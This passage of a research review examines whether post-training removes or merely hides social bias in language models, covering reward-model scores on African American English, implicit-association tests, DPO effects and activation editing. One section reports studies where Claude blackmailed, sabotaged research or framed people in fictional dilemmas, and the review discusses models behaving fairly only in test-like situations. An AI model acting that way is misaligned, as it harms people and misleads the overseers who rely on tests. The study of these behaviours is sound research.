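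Reward models may penalise the converted text partly because it sounds odd. AAE speakers rated text produced by the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and the rules were turning formal chatbot answers into a dialect that people use more often in conversation. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test because they were mostly tweets, which the researchers had to score without the prompt that reward models normally receive. The results are stronger evidence of a bias against AAE in chatbot-style answers than of a bias against the dialect everywhere.

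The reward models also tended to give higher scores to answers in standard English when the user had written in AAE. A language model trained on such scores would learn to reply to AAE in standard English. Some AAE speakers might feel corrected by this, though a chatbot that imitated their dialect might bother others more. Mire and colleagues argue that developers need to ask AAE speakers what they want.

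#### Favoured words, inconsistent scores

In Yang's tests of ten newer reward models, the results depended heavily on context. Yang first scored single tokens as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever, which had produced low scores for the names of many groups. Tokens found only in the AAE texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored on average about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". These tokens differ in meaning as well as dialect, and "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any variety of English, so the result doesn't show that reward models score text higher for being in AAE.

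Yang then gave the reward models whole problems with their correct answers, changing only the dialect of the problem. Five models gave higher scores when the problem was in standard English, three when it was in AAE, and two showed no clear difference. On average, programming problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in AAE. The effects were small and often favored AAE, though Yang describes them as a penalty for dialect in context.

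The starting model also affected the scores. The developer Ai2 built one reward model from the base version of Llama 8B and another from the post-trained version. The first scored problems in standard English 0.41 points higher than those in AAE, while the second scored those in AAE 0.19 points higher.

Even a consistent gap of this kind might do no harm in training, because it is between two prompts, like the gaps between academic fields that Song and colleagues measured, and not between two answers to the same prompt. Mire and colleagues found a four-point drop in accuracy, which is better evidence that AAE speakers would be worse off, but they didn't train a language model with the scores.

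## Does later training remove unequal treatment or only hide it?

Suppose a base model approves Anna Keller's loan more often than Amina Yusuf's, although their applications are identical except for the names. After post-training, the resulting assistant approves both equally often. The training may have removed the difference, so that Amina's name no longer affects the decision. The approval rates should then stay equal when the bank adds its own instructions, when a dialect or neighbourhood replaces the name as the clue to Amina's background, and when the model has to choose between the two women. Or the training may have hidden the difference by teaching the model to treat people equally only in situations that resemble a fairness test. Anna should then regain her advantage when the situation looks different enough from such a test.

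Post-training could also reverse the difference, so that the assistant approves Amina more often than Anna. Since all three hypotheses are about a change, the best test is to compare an assistant with its base model. Most studies test only the assistant, so they can't tell whether training removed a bias or the base model never had it.

### Word associations in models that pass direct tests

GPT-4 did well on direct tests of bias. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that it gave the correct answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions, that there was not enough information, 98% of the time. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which times responses, for chatbots. They gave the model a list of words and had it write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word.

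bias = (share of A's words that fit the stereotype of A) + (share of B's words that fit the stereotype of B) − 1

In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science, engineering or mathematics. The score for this answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, while random labelling would average zero. On another list, GPT-4 reached the maximum score of 1 by assigning all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

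That perfect split could come partly from a tendency to sort words into two neat groups, so it isn't necessarily a sign of extreme prejudice. A model that always split the words perfectly and matched "white" with the pleasant ones on 60% of lists would score 1 on those lists and −1 on the rest, for an average of 0.2. Averages over many lists are therefore more informative than single answers. Bai and colleagues tested eight chatbots from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and the average scores showed bias on 19 of them. Based on the published statistics, the overall average was about 0.42 standard deviations above zero. Larger models tended to score higher.

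Bai and colleagues also tested decisions. The model wrote short profiles of two people, then assigned each person one of two roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one, and to have Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings. The effect was smaller here, at about 0.22 standard deviations. This means that roughly 61% of decisions went against the marginalised group, where even-handed treatment would give 50%. The models refused about 20% of the decisions but none of the word lists. This fits the covering hypothesis, since the developers' safety training seems to have taught the models to treat some of the decisions as sensitive, but not the word lists.

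#### Does the association affect the decision?

Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's associations were linked to its decisions by having it complete a word-association task and then make a related decision. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. If half of decisions were discriminatory at a score of 0, about 73% would be at a score of 1.

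However, GPT-4 did the word-association and decision tasks in the same prompt. After writing "wedding – Julia", it may have given Julia the wedding workshop only because that matched its earlier answer. The biased decisions also appeared when the tasks were separate, but the estimated link between associations and decisions depends on the combined prompt. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision tasks closely mirror the word lists, which makes the tasks less realistic, and that researchers disagree about how well implicit bias predicts behaviour in both people and models.

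GPT-4 also showed less bias when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it chose between people. It agreed about equally often to give favourable roles to people from marginalised groups and to others (0.97 and 0.93, where 1 means it always agreed). But it still agreed more often to give unfavourable roles to people from marginalised groups (0.85 against 0.59). Bai and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have amplified bias in choices between people, because raters compare two answers at a time. They didn't test this, and comparing two answers to a question about cooking is quite different from comparing two people.

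Jia, Wen and colleagues later extended the test to medicine in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026). They found biased associations in all ten models they tested, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory medical decisions. Step-by-step reasoning didn't significantly reduce the associations. However, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which reused Bai and colleagues' word lists, reports that reasoning reduced them in some cases.

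None of these results shows what post-training changed. Yahia and colleagues' activation patching and Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 come closer, and both are more consistent with post-training hiding unequal treatment than with removing it completely.

### Counting reasoning tokens

Word lists measure which answer a model gives. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025 preprint; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2026) instead measures how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one version of the task, Lee and Lai gave models a rule such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", then told them to categorise a name such as Steve. In the other version, the rule linked men with family and women with career. Both versions are equally simple, so any extra reasoning tokens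 in the second suggest that the unusual pairing is harder for the model to process.

They ran ten such tests on five models, using 20 wordings of the request. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule contradicted the usual association. Its effects were significant in nine tests and ranged from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 had smaller effects, from 0.12 to 0.72, in eight tests. Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, showed the same general pattern.

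Extra tokens don't by themselves show unfair treatment. All five models also wrote more when told to treat insects as pleasant and flowers as unpleasant, so the measure picks up any unusual instruction. A model that writes more before it puts a woman's name under "career" has still followed the rule. The extra reasoning would matter if it led to more mistakes or a different decision, but Lee and Lai didn't test either possibility. The method also can't directly compare a model before and after post-training, because ordinary base models don't produce this kind of reasoning.

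Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on race and gender, using about 47 to 67 more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Its reasoning discussed bias far more often than the other models' did, and mentioned the Implicit Association Test by abbreviation in 16% of cases. Lee and Lai suggest that safety training caused the reversal. But Claude mentioned the test more often when the rule contradicted the stereotype, and it used fewer tokens in that condition, so recognising the test alone doesn't explain the difference.

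The models also refused different requests. Of Claude's refusals, 84% came when the rule matched the stereotype, while 85% of o3-mini's came when it didn't. Nearly all refusals were in the race tests, where either rule is insulting because it links African American or European American names with unpleasant words. Lee and Lai interpret o3-mini's refusals as resistance to answers that contradict stereotypes, but linking European American names with unpleasant words may have triggered them instead. In either case, the two developers' safety training seems to have protected different groups in the same test.

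### When training makes a gap larger

Post-training can also make an existing difference worse. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) tested four base models and three further versions of each. One version was trained on example answers, one on preference data through DPO, and one on both. The models are small and now old, but few later studies have compared so many training stages.

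The researchers had each model continue sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A separate program labelled each continuation by how it portrayed the person. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often continuations were negative for transgender and nonbinary people than for people described simply as men or women.

| Model | Base model | DPO only | Example answers only | Both |
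|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

Preference training alone clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, hardly changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. When training on example answers came first, the final gap was wider than in the base model in three of the four models. The same preference data can therefore have opposite effects on different base models, so a developer can't assume that data meant to make a model harmless will make it harmless to every group.

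Ovalle and colleagues suspect that the models learned some of the harm from the example answers. The preference data included insults and other harmful material to show how a model should refuse. Training on the good answers alone removes the contrast with bad ones, so a model might learn the harmful language without learning to avoid it. Ovalle and colleagues didn't test this by retraining the models on altered data.

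Some of the negative continuations describe mistreatment rather than express contempt. After DPO, Llama 13B wrote that a bigender person was afraid of being fired if their bosses found out. The program labelled this negative, although a sympathetic writer could have written it. Social rejection and hardship were among the most common themes in continuations that had become much more negative. A model that always gives transgender people tragic lives still portrays them unequally, but a developer would need different data to correct this than to correct hostility.

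The researchers also measured which stigmatising sentences DPO had made more probable. In DPO, the change in a model's probabilities acts as a reward:

r(x, y) = ln [π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x)]

If training doubles the probability of an insult about transgender people but doesn't change the probability of the same insult about women, the two versions have rewards of about 0.69 and 0. Across 15,600 such pairs, the version about transgender or nonbinary people had the higher reward 51% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. Preference training may have increased stigma, or it may just have made words such as "transgender" more probable in any sentence, including kind ones. These results can't distinguish the two explanations because all of the sentences were stigmatising. Running the same comparison on favourable sentences would show whether training had made those words more probable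 in general.

Developers were unlikely to notice such effects. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the documentation for 15 leading chatbots and found that the usual bias tests covered men and women but seldom transgender or nonbinary people.

### Taking group information out of a decision

The best results for removal come from training that targets a known bias. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) describes training three models with DPO on about 8,000 dialogues, each pairing a preferred, less biased answer with a more biased one. Measured gender bias fell in all three models, even when the prompt included documents containing stereotypes. This is a harder test than a plain question because the documents push the model towards the biased answer, but it still covers only question answering, not hiring or lending.

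Developers' own reports give little detail on this question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the results of a set of safety tests, including tests of bias, as "mixed" compared with the previous model. Because that description covers several subjects, it doesn't show whether bias rose or fell. Even a perfect score on standard tests would be consistent with training having either hidden bias or removed it, as GPT-4's results on BBQ were.

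Karvonen and Marks tried a different approach to the hiring gaps that returned when they added a company's details to the prompt. Instead of training the model again, they edited its internal state while it was processing a résumé. They first averaged the model's internal states over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u along which the model represents race. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint b between the two groups on that direction:

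v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the internal state before the edit and v′ is the state after it. Suppose the averages along the direction are 4 for one group and −2 for the other, so b is 1. Résumés at 3.5 and −1.2 both move to 1, and what the model represents in other directions doesn't change. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer and every token.

They tested the edit on four open models. When the prompt included Meta's details, the edit cut Mistral Small's gap from 11 percentage points to nearly zero. It also worked on résumés without names, where the only clue to race was an alumni group from a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. In that test and in a highly selective hiring scenario, gaps of up to 7.6 points fell below 2.5. The directions came from invented scenarios in which names or labels made race clear, so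 it is encouraging that they also worked on real résumés with such different clues.

After the correction, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points where there had been no bias to correct.

Since the edit changed little except the information about race and gender, the result is good evidence that the models were using that information to decide. Post-training hadn't removed this behavior, and instructions not to discriminate hadn't reliably prevented it. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training taught the models to do this.

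Deleting group information everywhere would also cause problems. A model that can't distinguish women from men would give worse medical advice, and Bai and colleagues point out that a "race-blind" model might be unable to recognise racial stereotypes. The method is better suited to a single decision that this information shouldn't affect. It requires access to the model's internal state, which customers of commercial chatbots don't have. Karvonen and Marks tested it on only two racial groups and two genders.

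### Did feedback reverse the bias?

In Karvonen and Marks's tests, Gao and colleagues' hiring audit and arctotherium's exchange rates, models mostly favoured groups that have historically faced discrimination. Bai and colleagues found a smaller example in their decision tests, where models tended to favour gay candidates. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training overcorrected a bias from the pretraining text.

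The college test is evidence against a simple version of the covering hypothesis, in which models have only learned to be careful when a prompt names a race. If that were true, a less direct clue should have brought back a preference for white candidates, but the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Yet Hofmann and colleagues found that another indirect clue, African American English (AAE), made models judge people more harshly. This may be because developers' training data include many examples about diversity in hiring but few about dialect. A model could then favour Black applicants in one setting and penalise AAE speakers in another, so a reversed gap in hiring doesn't show that the older associations have gone.

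The *BA-DPO* experiment showed that feedback can create a preference of this kind, but it tested only a bias that the researchers had planted. The evidence from ordinary training data is less direct. OLMo 7B's shift towards writing about women looks like a reversal, but the researchers also changed the prompts. In OLMo 3, post-training only extended a lean the base model already had.

None of the hiring or exchange-rate studies compared the assistants with their own base models, so none has shown that feedback reversed a preference. Researchers could test this by giving the same pairs of résumés to each published checkpoint of an open model and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which even a base model provides. If the preference reversed during preference training, they could repeat that stage without the comparisons that mention race or gender. If the reversal then disappeared,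 that would be strong evidence that those comparisons had caused it.

### How far does the training carry over?

Developers can't train a model on every decision it might make about people, so removing unequal treatment depends on whether training on some cases carries over to others. The most detailed recent evidence concerns other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers in the training data also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

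Kutasov and colleagues got a similar improvement from much less data by training Claude on conversations in which it advises users facing ethical dilemmas. These conversations differ greatly from the tests, in which the model itself has to act, and the training also improved the results of a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas close to the test had improved the test score but not the audit results. Such training can leave a developer worse off, because it hides a problem that the test would otherwise have revealed.

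However, adding an explanation to a training example is not enough if the explanation is poor. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and they can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that generalize, and they describe several failures. For example, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name. Their results show that broad improvement is possible, while Lindsey describes what usually happens.

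Neither is about how models treat social groups, and how a model handles blackmail may not predict how it handles hiring. A model can refuse blackmail by recognising a single act as wrong. Unequal treatment usually shows up only across many decisions, each of which looks reasonable by itself, so a model might give excellent reasons for equal treatment and still prefer one group by a few percentage points.

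The closest evidence on groups is mixed. Improvements carried over better in Kumar, He and colleagues' reward models than in Kondapally and colleagues' training on dialect. Both teams corrected the scores or the data but did not teach the models reasons for equal treatment. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether teaching a model why it should treat applicants equally would work better on decisions that differ from those in its training.
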